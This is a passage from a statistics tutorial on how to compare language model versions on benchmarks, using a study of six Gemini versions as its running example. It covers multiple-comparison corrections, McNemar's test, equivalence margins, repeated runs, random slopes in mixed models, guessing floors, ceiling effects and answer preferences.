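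The simpler formula also combines evidence across comparisons. Pro's average advantage over Flash is 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.16, so it is clearly above zero even though the most recent comparison is inconclusive.

This arrangement fits Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' description of near-exponential growth better than the single sequence did. Each generation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by between five and six. But there are only two steps to compare, and equal steps per generation are not necessarily equal steps per year. Google also released a 2.0 generation, which is not in the study, so the first step may count as two. The last row compares a 3.0 Flash with a 3.1 Pro, so any improvement between those releases counts as part of the Pro advantage.

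### Testing many differences

Six versions allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If all the versions were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. Comparisons that share versions are not independent, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every *p*-value by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and finds more real effects. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that is no longer significant. In GSM-Symbolic, only phi-2's result remains significant after Holm's correction across the 20 models. Among the five steps between successive Gemini versions, the step from 2.5 Flash to 2.5 Pro has an adjusted *p*-value of about .045 with Holm and .075 with Bonferroni.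 Because the standard errors are approximate, it is unclear whether this difference is significant.

When every comparison uses the same baseline, Dunnett's test is usually a better choice because it accounts for the shared baseline. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, used it to choose a language model for a survey of machine learning papers. Eight models answered yes/no questions about 200 papers. The researchers fitted a mixed model with fixed effects for the language model and the question and a random intercept for the paper, then compared seven of the models with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of the seven differed significantly from it.

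Partial pooling in a Bayesian hierarchical model pulls extreme differences towards the average and so reduces false alarms, but only for effects that share a prior whose spread the model estimates. If the versions have separate, wide priors, the Bayesian counterpart of fixed effects, the model does not pool them and the multiple-comparisons problem remains. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a Bayesian hierarchical model needs no correction because it estimates everything at once, but that argument does not hold in this case.

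### "Not significant" and "equivalent"

A non-significant difference may only mean that there were too few data to detect one. McGinness and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for their survey partly because it did not differ significantly from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The odds ratio between the two was 1.15, with an unadjusted 95% confidence interval of about 0.91 to 1.46, so a considerable difference is still possible.

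Their outcome was also whether a model answered "yes", not whether it was right. Two models can answer "yes" equally often but for different papers. A separate check supports their choice more strongly, because in it the five strongest models gave the same answers at least 90% of the time.

They also propose a general rule for choosing the smallest adequate model. A model is acceptable if its accuracy falls short of the best model's by no more than their combined uncertainty. This rewards small samples, because testing fewer questions increases the uncertainty and makes more models acceptable.

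Luettgau and colleagues use a rule with a similar problem, based on intervals of probable accuracy. They treat two models as different if the intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. If thorough testing puts one model between 79% and 81%, and a handful of tasks puts another between 60% and 95%, the two would count as equivalent even though the second could be 20 points worse. Requiring no overlap is also too strict a test for a difference. Calculating an interval for the difference itself is better.

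To show equivalence, the analyst decides how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two methods for combining human and AI judgments, using a margin of one percentage point either way. In one method, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks any tie. Across ten data sets, the second method was more accurate by 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27, well outside the margin.

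For the most skilled third of the participants, the gain was 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.2. The interval excludes zero but includes gains too small to matter. Berger and colleagues put the probability of a gain above one point at 92%. A single *p*-value would not have distinguished a nonzero gain from one large enough to matter.

With the same margin, 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro are neither clearly different nor equivalent. The gap is 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 4.5 if the versions disagree on about 34 items, as the fitted model implies. If they were equally accurate but still disagreed at that rate, a benchmark would need about 6,800 items to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within one point. Most benchmarks are too small to show that two good versions are equally accurate to within a point.

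### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is a much simpler way to compare just two versions. It ignores the items that both versions get right and those that both get wrong. If the versions are equally good, each remaining item is equally likely to favor either one. The test measures how surprising the observed split would be in that case.

On digit matching, 2.5 Pro was right on all 18 items and 1.5 Flash on 12, so there were six items that only 2.5 Pro answered correctly. If either model were equally likely to be the correct one on each of those six, the chance of a split this uneven in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or .03. Separation doesn't affect this test because the test doesn't estimate a coefficient.

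The test requires the answers to individual items because the two accuracies alone don't determine its result. 3.1 Pro answered eight more items correctly than 3.0 Flash. Given the scores on the nine tests, the split could range from 10 wins and 2 losses (*p* = .04) to 30 wins and 22 losses (*p* = .33). The fitted model estimates 21 wins and 13 losses, which gives *p* = .23, close to the .17 from the approximate Wald test.

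McNemar's test needs no assumption about how item difficulty is distributed. It uses the same information as the conditional logistic regression described earlier, applied to one pair of versions. The mixed model also uses the results of the other four Gemini versions, which help to establish how hard each item is. This matters most for versions far apart in ability, which almost always disagree in the same direction. For 1.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, the log odds ratio would have a standard error of about 0.65 if it were estimated from their wins and losses alone, compared with 0.34 in the published model.

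McNemar's test is simpler, but it assumes that items are independent. If two models answered the 5,000 GSM-Symbolic variants, the test would count 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent results and exaggerate the evidence. Repeated runs cause the same problem unless the analyst first reduces them to one result per item. McNemar's test is probably the better choice for comparing two versions with one run each on unrelated items, because less can go wrong.

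## Uneven gains and how far a result extends

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 94.9% on the 428 items can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. The score on a second attempt at the same items could change only because the model sometimes changes its answers, while a new set of items could also happen to be easier or harder.

Keller and colleagues compared ways of calculating this uncertainty for 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). Evaluators usually divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, this method made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide, because it counts differences in question difficulty as a source of error even though the questions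 are fixed. The usual intervals are valid for generalised accuracy, but they were the widest of the three compared. Running each question several times gave narrower intervals, and a GLMM gave the narrowest. The GLMM is more precise because it makes more assumptions, so its intervals are better only if those assumptions roughly hold. NIST adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

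A GLMM can also split the variance of the scores into between-question and within-question variance. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Penguins in a Table (word problems about small tables of data) and Formal Fallacies (judging whether an argument is valid). Their scores on the penguin task varied less within each question, but more between questions, than their scores on Formal Fallacies.

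If a model scores 83% on 100 questions, the variance of a single answer is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, however the model reaches that score. If it always solves the same 83 questions and always fails the other 17, all the variance is between questions, and a second run would only repeat the first. If it has an 83% chance on every question, all the variance is within questions, and a second run is as informative as 100 new questions.

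### What repeated runs add

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. With *n* independent items and *K* runs of each,

variance of the average score = (variance between items + average variance within items / *K*) / *n*

Extra runs of each item reduce only the variance within items. If the chances of success on the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. Running each item twice instead of once then removes a third of the total variance, and running it four times removes half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

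Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to reduce chance variation with less computation. Suppose the questions are true/false, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and at temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer. A single run's score on a randomly chosen question has variance 1/4 at the original temperature and at zero. Averaging repeated runs could remove up to two thirds of that variance at the original temperature, but it can't remove any at zero.

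Repeated runs are especially useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the remaining noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 1,000 runs of each, the standard error due to chance in the answers was typically more than twice the standard error due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with only 164 problems, the standard error of the difference between two models that each solve about half the problems is about 6 percentage points without pairing the results by question, 4 with pairing, and 1 or 2 with both pairing and averaging over many runs.

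The part that averaging can't remove is the variation in the true gain from one item to the next. This variation is small if the better model is slightly better on every item, and large if it is much better on some items and worse on others. Wang's results suggest that the gains are fairly even across items on many benchmarks.

### Standard errors without a mixed model

Miller's method for comparing two models needs no regression. The standard error is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two models' scores, divided by the square root of the number of items. For Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro, which disagree on about 34 items according to the fitted regression, the standard error is 1.36 percentage points. It would be 1.63 if the two versions had answered different items.

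The same quantities show how many items a comparison needs. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ,

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/*K*_A + σ²_B/*K*_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true gain between items, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the two models' average variances within items. In Miller's example, the chances of success are again spread evenly and are correlated at 0.5 between the two models, and there is no noise from runs. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of three points then takes 969 items. The calculation uses ω² = 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so the answer should be about 727. With the usual noise from runs, it takes about 3,600 items with one run each, or 1,000 items with ten.

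Items that come in groups need a clustered standard error. It adds up each group's deviations from the overall average before squaring them, so items in a group that all deviate in the same direction count as one large deviation instead of many small ones. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44.

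These formulas make no assumption about how difficulty is distributed, and they give results directly in percentage points. However, they assume enough items for averages to follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that such methods suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but understate the uncertainty on small ones, and they advise against using them below a few hundred. Six of the nine Gemini tests have fewer than 40 items. For 2.5 Pro's perfect score on the 18 digit-matching items, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, which also shows no uncertainty, whereas an exact interval would run from 81% to 100%.

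In the conference talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, statistical software developers Kuhn and Couch (2025) accept that Miller's formulas are correct but call the approach "very myopic" because established regression models already cover nearly every variation of the problem. In their example, three language models each answered 25 questions about the R language three times. Claude 4 Sonnet's odds of a higher score were 1.73 times those of GPT-4.1 (*p* = .156). Their mixed model has a random intercept for the question but no term for how each language model does on each question, so it treats the three runs as more or less independent evidence. Averaging the runs first, as Miller recommends, avoids this mistake.

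### One gain for nine tests

In the Gemini regression, the log-odds for a version on a given item are β_0 + β_v + u_t + w_i. Subtracting one version's log-odds from another's on the same item cancels the test effect u_t and the item effect w_i. The random intercepts therefore describe how much tests and items differ in difficulty, but not how much the gain differs between them. The standard error of the gain covers only chance in the answers, so it would be the same size whether every test had improved equally or only half of them had improved.

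The step from 1.5 Flash to 2.5 Flash shows what this leaves out. The regression assigns a gain of 1.69 to every test, with a standard error of 0.24. The raw gains look like this:

| Test | Items | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash | Gain in log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 176 | 181 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| Algebra in words | 39 | 18 | 34 | 2.07 | 0.58 |
| Matching digits | 18 | 12 | 17 | 2.14 | 1.14 |
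| Reversing digits | 18 | 7 | 12 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Sorting digits | 18 | 11 | 13 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Sorting digits and letters | 18 | 9 | 17 | 2.83 | 1.13 |
| Pattern completion | 45 | 13 | 24 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Algebra in pictures | 39 | 12 | 27 | 1.62 | 0.49 |
| Missing parts of pictures | 49 | 26 | 26 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

2.5 Flash did no better than 1.5 Flash on the missing-parts test but nearly doubled the score on algebra in words. The gains in the table are averages over the items in a test, so they are not directly comparable to 1.69, which applies to a single item. With the item variance of 3.37, the attenuation formula converts 1.69 to about 1.15. A gain of that size would have raised the missing-parts score from 26 to about 38.

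Comparing only the two most different tests exaggerates the unevenness, since some spread would appear by chance. The usual test of whether all nine gains could be equal gives χ²(8) = 15.2 and *p* = .055. The result is probably too conservative, because the standard errors in the table don't account for both versions answering the same items. But the normal approximation is poor for the two tests on which 2.5 Flash made a single error. This step therefore provides some, but not conclusive, evidence of uneven gains.

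A rough estimate of the standard deviation of the true gains, after subtracting the spread expected from chance, is 0.57 on the scale of the table, or 0.84 on the scale of the regression. If we regard the nine tests as a sample, as the regression does, the standard error of the average gain should then be

√(0.24² + 0.84²/9) = 0.37

instead of 0.24. The 95% interval for the odds ratio widens from 3.4–8.7 to about 2.6–11. The average gain is still clearly above zero, but the gain on one new test is much harder to predict. In the log-odds of the table, it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 2.7.

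Miller's clustered formula leads to a similar conclusion in percentage points. Overall accuracy rose by 15.7 points in this step. The ordinary paired standard error is about 2.2 points, and clustering by test raises it to 6.8. Much of the increase in standard error comes from the large vocabulary test, which had little room to improve. An even simpler method treats the nine tests as nine data points, which gives an average gain of 24.2 points with a standard error of 5.5.

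### Language and vision

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues base their main conclusion, that Gemini's abilities grew unevenly, on the raw accuracies. They give two main examples, and the numbers support one better than the other.

One is algebra, which they describe as maturing far more rapidly in words than in pictures. 2.5 Pro scored 35 out of 39 in words and 27 in pictures, but 1.5 Flash had already scored higher in words, 18 against 12. The gap widened by 0.70 in log-odds between those two versions, with a standard error of about 0.79, so the change could easily be chance. 3.1 Pro scored 38 on both tests, which means the picture test gained more items overall. It would be more accurate to say that algebra in pictures was harder for the early versions and that later versions closed the gap.

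The missing-parts test is a stronger example. From 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, performance on it rose by 1.24 in log-odds, compared with 4.45 for algebra in pictures, a difference of 3.21 with a standard error of about 1.16. But both tests use pictures, so this comparison is evidence of uneven growth within vision. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also call this ability "largely stagnant", which fits the first three versions (53%, 55% and 53%) much better than the last three (63%, 69% and 80%).

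### Interactions and random slopes

There are two ways to let the gain differ between tests, and they answer different questions. A *version-by-test interaction* gives each named test its own fixed gain. A *random slope* treats the tests' gains as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread. With the Gemini data, an analyst could choose from these formulas:

| Right-hand side of the formula | Question it answers |
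|---|---|
| `version * test + (1 \| item)` | Did these nine tests improve by different amounts? |
| `version + (version \| test) + (1 \| item)` | How much would the gains vary among tests like these? |
| `version + (1 \| test) + (1 \| test:version) + (1 \| item)` | The same, with one variance for all versions |
| `version * visual + (version \| test) + (1 \| item)` | Do tests with pictures improve more slowly than others? |

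The interaction adds 40 coefficients, five for each test after the first. Several of them have no finite estimate because of the perfect scores, but a likelihood-ratio test with 40 degrees of freedom can still compare the fit with and without them. A significant result would establish that the nine tests improved unequally in log-odds, but not necessarily in percentage points, because gains can be unequal on one scale and equal on the other.

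The variable `visual` in the last formula marks the three picture tests. A claim about vision in general depends on how much picture tests differ from one another, and three tests provide little evidence about that, however many items each one has. If we left out the slope for `test`, the regression would treat the 133 picture items as 133 independent observations of how vision improves.

### Maximal or parsimonious?

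Psycholinguists have argued for years about how many random slopes to include. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recommend the maximal structure, which includes every slope the design allows. They imagine a pet-food company that feeds two recipes to seven cats for four weeks. Some cats eat more than others at every meal, but this affects both recipes equally, so it can't create a false difference between them. Some cats may also prefer one recipe. If four or five of the seven happen to prefer the second, it will look better even if cats in general have no preference, and more meals with the same seven cats won't correct this. A random intercept for each cat accounts for differences in appetite, but the model also needs a random slope for recipe to account for differences in preference.

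When effects vary and the model leaves out the slopes, it produces too many false positives. Barr and colleagues call the rates potentially "catastrophically high". They also distrust using the data to choose which slopes to keep, because a small experiment may fail to detect a slope that matters and because there is no accepted criterion for choosing.

Their rule is to include a slope wherever the data contain more than one observation for each combination of unit and condition. Each Gemini version answered at least 18 items in every test, so under this rule the model needs a slope by test. In a follow-up, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, Barr (2013) calls the original advice on interactions correct but inadequate. That advice was to include a random slope for an interaction only if all its factors vary within a unit. A test either has pictures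 or it doesn't, so no test can have its own slope for `version * visual`. The model still needs a by-test slope for `version`, because otherwise a few unusual tests could look like a difference between vision and language.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) object in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that maximal models miss real effects. They simulated a reaction-time experiment in which 50 people respond to 20 items under two conditions that differ by 25 milliseconds. When the effect was the same for every person and item, the model with intercepts only detected it 45.5% of the time and the maximal model 36.4%. When there was no true effect, their false positive rates were 5.1% and 3.0% respectively, so the maximal model was stricter than necessary.

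They recommend a *parsimonious* model, which keeps only the slopes that the data support. The analyst starts with the maximal model and simplifies it step by step until the fit becomes significantly worse, using a lenient threshold of .2 to avoid removing too much. When effects varied only slightly, this procedure gave more power than the maximal model and had a similar false positive rate. When they varied a lot, it nearly always kept the maximal model. Both approaches remain in use, according to *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand foreign accents.

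Both sets of simulations used continuous outcomes, so the exact rates don't carry over to right and wrong answers. But neither side defends leaving out a slope when the effect clearly varies. For the Gemini data, the more practical problem is that the maximal model would have to estimate 21 variances and covariances from nine tests. Matuschek and colleagues warn that models too complex for their data often produce meaningless correlations of exactly 1 or −1. The third formula in the table is probably the best compromise. It adds only one variance, but it assumes that a test's deviation in one version is unrelated to its deviation in the next. That assumption is doubtful for the missing-parts test, which fell behind in 2.5 Flash and stayed behind.

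### One run per item

We might also want a slope for each item, since a new version may be much better at some questions and no better at others. With one run per item, the data can't show this. Suppose 3.1 Pro gets 10 of 20 hard items right. It may have a 50% chance on each, or it may reliably solve ten and reliably fail the other ten. A second run would distinguish the two, because its results would match the first run's on about half of the items if each is a 50% chance, and on all 20 if the model is reliable.

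Barr and colleagues make the same point about people and words. If each person sees each word once, we can't separate that person's particular response to the word from leftover noise. We can separate out patterns that several items share, because those items act as repeated measurements. This is why a single run is enough to estimate a by-test slope, and why Luo and colleagues could map the strengths of 1,348 models from their answers to thousands of items.

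The fitted Gemini regression implies that about 54% of the variance in 1.5 Flash's answers is within items, and so due to chance rather than stable differences. This assumes that versions have no lasting strengths on particular items beyond what their overall ability predicts. If they do have such strengths, part of the 54% is stable and would reappear in a second run.

Leaving out item slopes does little harm to the standard errors when there is only one run, because the unmodelled variation becomes part of the noise in each answer, which the standard errors already account for. It does more harm when an analyst adds runs without adding a term such as `(1 | item:version)`, as happened with the repeated chatbot judgments described earlier. Leaving out the slope for tests is harmful even with one run, since each test contributes many answers.

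### Slopes for individual questions

Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024), in *TRIAGE*, collected enough answers to estimate question-level slopes. They gave six language models 87 descriptions of patients in a mass-casualty incident, taken from training material for medical staff. The model had to assign each patient to one of four treatment priorities. Combining five prompts with three wordings of the task gave up to 15 answers per question from each model. They then compared the models two at a time, with the formula

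`correct_answer ~ model * prompt_type + (1 + model | question_id) + (1 | syntax)`

The term `(1 + model | question_id)` gives each question its own difficulty and its own gap between the two models. The average differences below are for the prompt without any added ethical or adversarial instructions:

| Comparison | Average difference | Variance of the slope | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
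| GPT-3.5 over Mistral | 1.41 | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| Mixtral over GPT-3.5 | 0.94 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku over Mixtral | 0.36 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 over Claude 3 Haiku | 0.15 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 | −0.19 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

In every comparison, the gap between the models varies across questions by far more than its average. Claude 3 Haiku was ahead of Mixtral by 0.36 on average, but the standard deviation of the gap was 3.9, so the fitted model implies that Haiku has the better chance of answering correctly on only about 54% of questions. The two models would often disagree about individual patients, but a buyer who read only that they did not differ significantly might conclude that they are interchangeable.

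The slopes also account for most of the uncertainty in the average. Variation between questions alone contributes a standard error of 3.9/√87, or 0.42, to the comparison of Haiku with Mixtral, and the full standard error is about 0.50. A model with only random intercepts would have left out this contribution and made the standard error much too small.

These variances seem to conflict with Wang's finding that gains are fairly even across questions. This may be partly because Kirch and colleagues set the temperature to zero. A model that gives the same answer under nearly every prompt is either almost always right or almost always wrong about a given patient, which pushes its log-odds to extremes. The 15 answers also come from different prompts and wordings, so their variation reflects sensitivity to phrasing rather than the randomness of repeated runs. Several of the pairs compare models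 from different developers, which probably differ more in their particular strengths than successive versions from one developer do.

### When the average change is zero

An interaction can matter even when the versions do not differ overall. Before comparing ChatGPT and Bard, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three successive OpenAI models (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT) whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were correct. Each model judged every sentence ten times, for 2,400 judgments in total.

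The models' accuracies were 59.0%, 55.6% and 57.0%. Adding the model to the regression did not significantly improve the fit (χ²(2) = 2.97, *p* = .227), so an analyst who stopped there would have reported no change between releases. But adding both the model and its interaction with grammaticality improved the fit much more (χ²(4) = 235.84). Nearly all of that improvement comes from the interaction, since the model alone accounts for only 2.97.

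Text-davinci-003 was right about almost all the grammatical sentences (95% confidence interval for accuracy, 95% to 99%) and wrong about most of the ungrammatical ones (8% to 19%). The releases had changed a great deal, mainly in how often they answered "yes", but the changes cancelled out in the average. The interaction was smaller but still highly significant (χ²(2) = 27.40) when Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, so repeated judgments do not explain the result.

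This interaction was easy to find because the design included two labeled kinds of sentence, with 40 of each. Without these labels, the analyst would have seen three models with nearly equal scores. Slopes for individual items would have revealed some variation, but the analyst would then have had to work out what the affected items had in common. An average of zero is therefore most informative when the analyst has planned which groups of items to check.

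### Six versions from one developer

Random effects for tests and items help a conclusion extend to other tests and items, but not to other language models. The Gemini versions are fixed effects, so the coefficients describe only those six releases.

This is Clark's fallacy with the roles reversed, because adding items does not support a claim about other models when the same six versions answer them all. With 10,000 items we could measure the improvement from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro very precisely, but we would still have only one example of how a developer's models improved. Versions from the same developer probably share much of their training data, methods and staff, so six Gemini versions count as little more than one observation for a claim about language models in general.

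Galatzer-Levy and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions about generative models in general. They suggest that the slow progress on missing parts points to a "fundamental architectural bottleneck" that scaling may not overcome. Testing this would require models with different architectures but otherwise similar training, which six Gemini releases can't provide. They also report uneven progress in visual reasoning among the four OpenAI models in the study that can process images. This helps somewhat, but two developers are too few to estimate how much developers differ.

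The grammar studies show that a lack of improvement across some releases may not extend to other releases and sentences. In the earlier study, three successive OpenAI releases judged grammar with nearly the same accuracy. In the later study, which used different sentences, ChatGPT-4 did much better than ChatGPT-3.5.

A study meant to support general claims would test several versions from each of many developers and let the gain vary by developer, with a term such as `(generation | developer)`. The number of developers would then limit the precision of those claims, just as the number of tests limits the precision of claims about new tests. Even the number of developers would probably overstate the amount of independent evidence, because Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions. Wang suspects this happens because developers train them on similar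 data with similar methods.

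## Guessing, ceilings, answer preferences and leaked items

The Gemini regression gives each item a single difficulty for all six versions and lets the chance of a correct answer fall to almost zero. These assumptions often fail for benchmark items, because a version can guess, favour certain answers or have seen a question during training. Its coefficient then reflects more than ability.

### Guessing

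On a logistic curve, the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero as items get harder. For an item two standard deviations harder than average, the fitted log-odds for 1.5 Flash are 0.56 − 2 × 1.84 = −3.12, which is about a 4% chance of a correct answer. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues offered five options per question in the vocabulary, pattern-completion and word-algebra tests and four in the memory tests, so a blind guess would be right 20% or 25% of the time.

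The three-parameter logistic model from educational testing adds a floor:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the version's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how steeply the curve rises, and *c* is the floor. One way to read the formula is that a version knows the answer with the probability given by the logistic curve, and otherwise guesses and is right with probability *c*.

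Leaving out the guessing floor makes the gap between a weak and a strong version look too small. Suppose that on a five-option item the log-odds of knowing the answer are −3 for the weak version and 1 for the strong one. Guessing raises the weak version's chance of a correct answer from 5% to 24%, and the strong version's from 73% to 78%. The log-odds of a correct answer are then −1.16 and 1.29, so the gap appears to be 2.46 instead of 4.

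For the average score on a test, the usual correction is (accuracy − *c*)/(1 − *c*). It changes one of the two gains compared earlier and hardly affects the other:

| | Vocabulary | Pattern completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash, observed | 95.7% | 28.9% |
| 1.5 Flash, corrected | 94.6% | 11.1% |
| 3.1 Pro, observed | 99.5% | 80.0% |
| 3.1 Pro, corrected | 99.3% | 75.0% |
| Gain in log-odds, observed | 2.12 | 2.29 |
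| Gain in log-odds, corrected | 2.13 | 3.18 |

The correction makes the estimates less precise. The standard error of the pattern-completion gain rises from about 0.50 to 0.94, because 1.5 Flash got only 13 items right and guessing alone would yield nine. If it had got exactly nine right, its corrected log-odds would be minus infinity. The apparent lead of pattern completion over vocabulary could therefore easily be due to chance.

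Guessing can also make item difficulty seem to affect strong models more than weak ones. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They estimated how steeply each model's accuracy fell as science and mathematics questions required longer chains of reasoning. Accuracy seemed to fall more steeply for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. But weak models were already near the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Data simulated from a three-parameter model without any such effect gave an even stronger correlation, −0.90. When Paquin and Jain included the guessing floor in their statistical model, a small effect remained. An analyst who tests whether Gemini's gains depend on item difficulty,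 without allowing for guessing, could likewise mistake the effect of the floor for a real difference.

A language model that doesn't know an answer rarely picks at random. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) cautions that the guessing floor may also reflect memorisation, learned shortcuts or a habit of choosing certain options. Evidence is mixed on whether estimating the floor helps. In that paper, the three-parameter model, which includes a floor, did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On WinoGrande, a test of pronoun interpretation, the model without a floor estimated ability more accurately under the strictest stopping rule, but it needed 198 items, compared with 70 for the three-parameter model. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) compares models with one to four parameters per item and finds no consistent improvement from adding parameters.

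With six versions, fixing *c* at one divided by the number of options is safer than estimating it. lme4 can do this with a custom link function, but Bayesian software is more convenient when the number of options varies between tests. Asking for open-ended answers removes most of the guessing problem. Repeating runs with the options reordered also helps, since a lucky guess is unlikely to succeed every time.

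### Items that separate versions sharply or weakly

The parameter *a* is the item's *discrimination*. Without the floor, the three-parameter model becomes the two-parameter model:

log-odds = *a*(θ − *b*)

If a new version's ability is 1 higher, its odds of a correct answer are 7.4 times as high on an item with a discrimination of 2, but only 1.6 times as high on an item with a discrimination of 0.5. Setting *a* to 1 for every item gives Rasch's model. The Gemini regression also treats all items as equally discriminating, so its version coefficients average over items that may respond very differently to an improvement.

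The two-parameter model can rank versions differently from their raw scores. When every version answers every item, its estimate of a version's ability depends on the sum of *a* over the items the version solved, so sharply discriminating items count for more. In practice this may change little. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) fitted a variant of the two-parameter model to scores on 820 reasoning problems. Estimated ability and the plain average score correlated at about 0.99 across the 47 combinations of model and settings they report.

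Six answers per item are far too few to estimate 428 discriminations, so an analyst with only the Gemini data could estimate at most one discrimination per test. Paquin and Jain had 1,000 answers per item, and when they split their models into two random halves, the item difficulties from the two halves correlated at 0.992.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because random halves of the 1,000 models contain near-copies of each other. Only 869 of the models were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. When Paquin and Jain compared 99 early models with 606 recent ones, the correlation between the two sets of question difficulties fell to 0.83. Measurement noise alone would have lowered it only to 0.97, so some questions had become easier or harder relative to the rest.

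The wording of a question was a weak predictor of its difficulty. Nine measures of a question's language and logical structure explained 3.6% of the variance in difficulty. A neural network given the question and its options explained about 13%, and the name of the subject alone explained about 14%. This supports giving each item its own random intercept instead of predicting its difficulty from its text.

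Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mixes two separable abilities, one for science and mathematics and one for everything else. Their evidence for two abilities is statistically clear, but the estimated correlation between them is 0.965, so a single score loses little information for most models. They also found that 22% of the top 50 models overall were not in the top 50 for science and mathematics. Random groups of whole subjects gave the same percentage, so it is weak evidence for a special divide between science and mathematics and the other subjects.

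Low discrimination can also mean that an item is faulty. If the answer key is wrong, strong versions fail as often as weak ones, or more often. Of 5,984 MMLU questions that other researchers had rechecked, 374 (6.25%) had errors, and these were much harder than the rest. At the same rate, the Gemini benchmark would have about 27 faulty items, more than the 22 that 3.1 Pro failed. An analyst should check the answer keys before treating those failures as limits of the model.

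### Ceilings

In the Gemini regression, the information that one answer gives about a version's ability is *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the version's chance of solving the item. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%. 3.1 Pro has a 98.9% chance of solving an average item, so its answer gives only 0.011, and about 23 average items give as much information as one item at 50%.

This is why the standard errors of the version coefficients grow from 0.22 for 1.5 Pro to 0.34 for 3.1 Pro, although every version answered the same number of items. The most recent comparison is affected most. Of the 428 items, 3.0 Flash failed 30 and 3.1 Pro failed 22, so both versions solved at least 376 of the same items, which provide no evidence about which version is better. These include all 72 memory items, and these perfect scores also cause the separation problem described earlier.

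The ceiling also changes what the coefficients measure. Pattern completion and missing parts of pictures accounted for 19 of the 22 failures by 3.1 Pro, so any further improvement in the overall coefficient would have to come mostly from those two tests. The early versions had room to improve on everything except vocabulary. The last step in the sequence of six coefficients therefore depends on a narrower set of abilities than the first, even though the sequence looks like steady progress on one scale.

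Random effects cannot recover information that the answers do not contain, so the remedy for a ceiling is harder items. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues recommend generating synthetic tests with adjustable difficulty and periodically recalibrating them against a reference version. The memory tests are the easiest to extend, since their difficulty depends on the length of the string. Some older versions should also answer the new items, so that harder questions are not mistaken for a weaker version. GIM is further from its ceiling, since the strongest model got full marks on only about 39% of the problems.

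### Answer preferences

Two versions can have equal ability and still succeed on different items because they tend to give different answers. Luo and colleagues found many such cases with their map of 1,348 models and the BIG-Bench Hard items. In symbols, their equation is:

log-odds = θ_m + β_i − ‖*z*_m − *w*_i‖

Here θ_m is the overall performance of model *m*, β_i is the ease of item *i*, and the last term is the distance between their positions on the map. The software chooses the positions to fit the right and wrong answers, without using the content of the questions.

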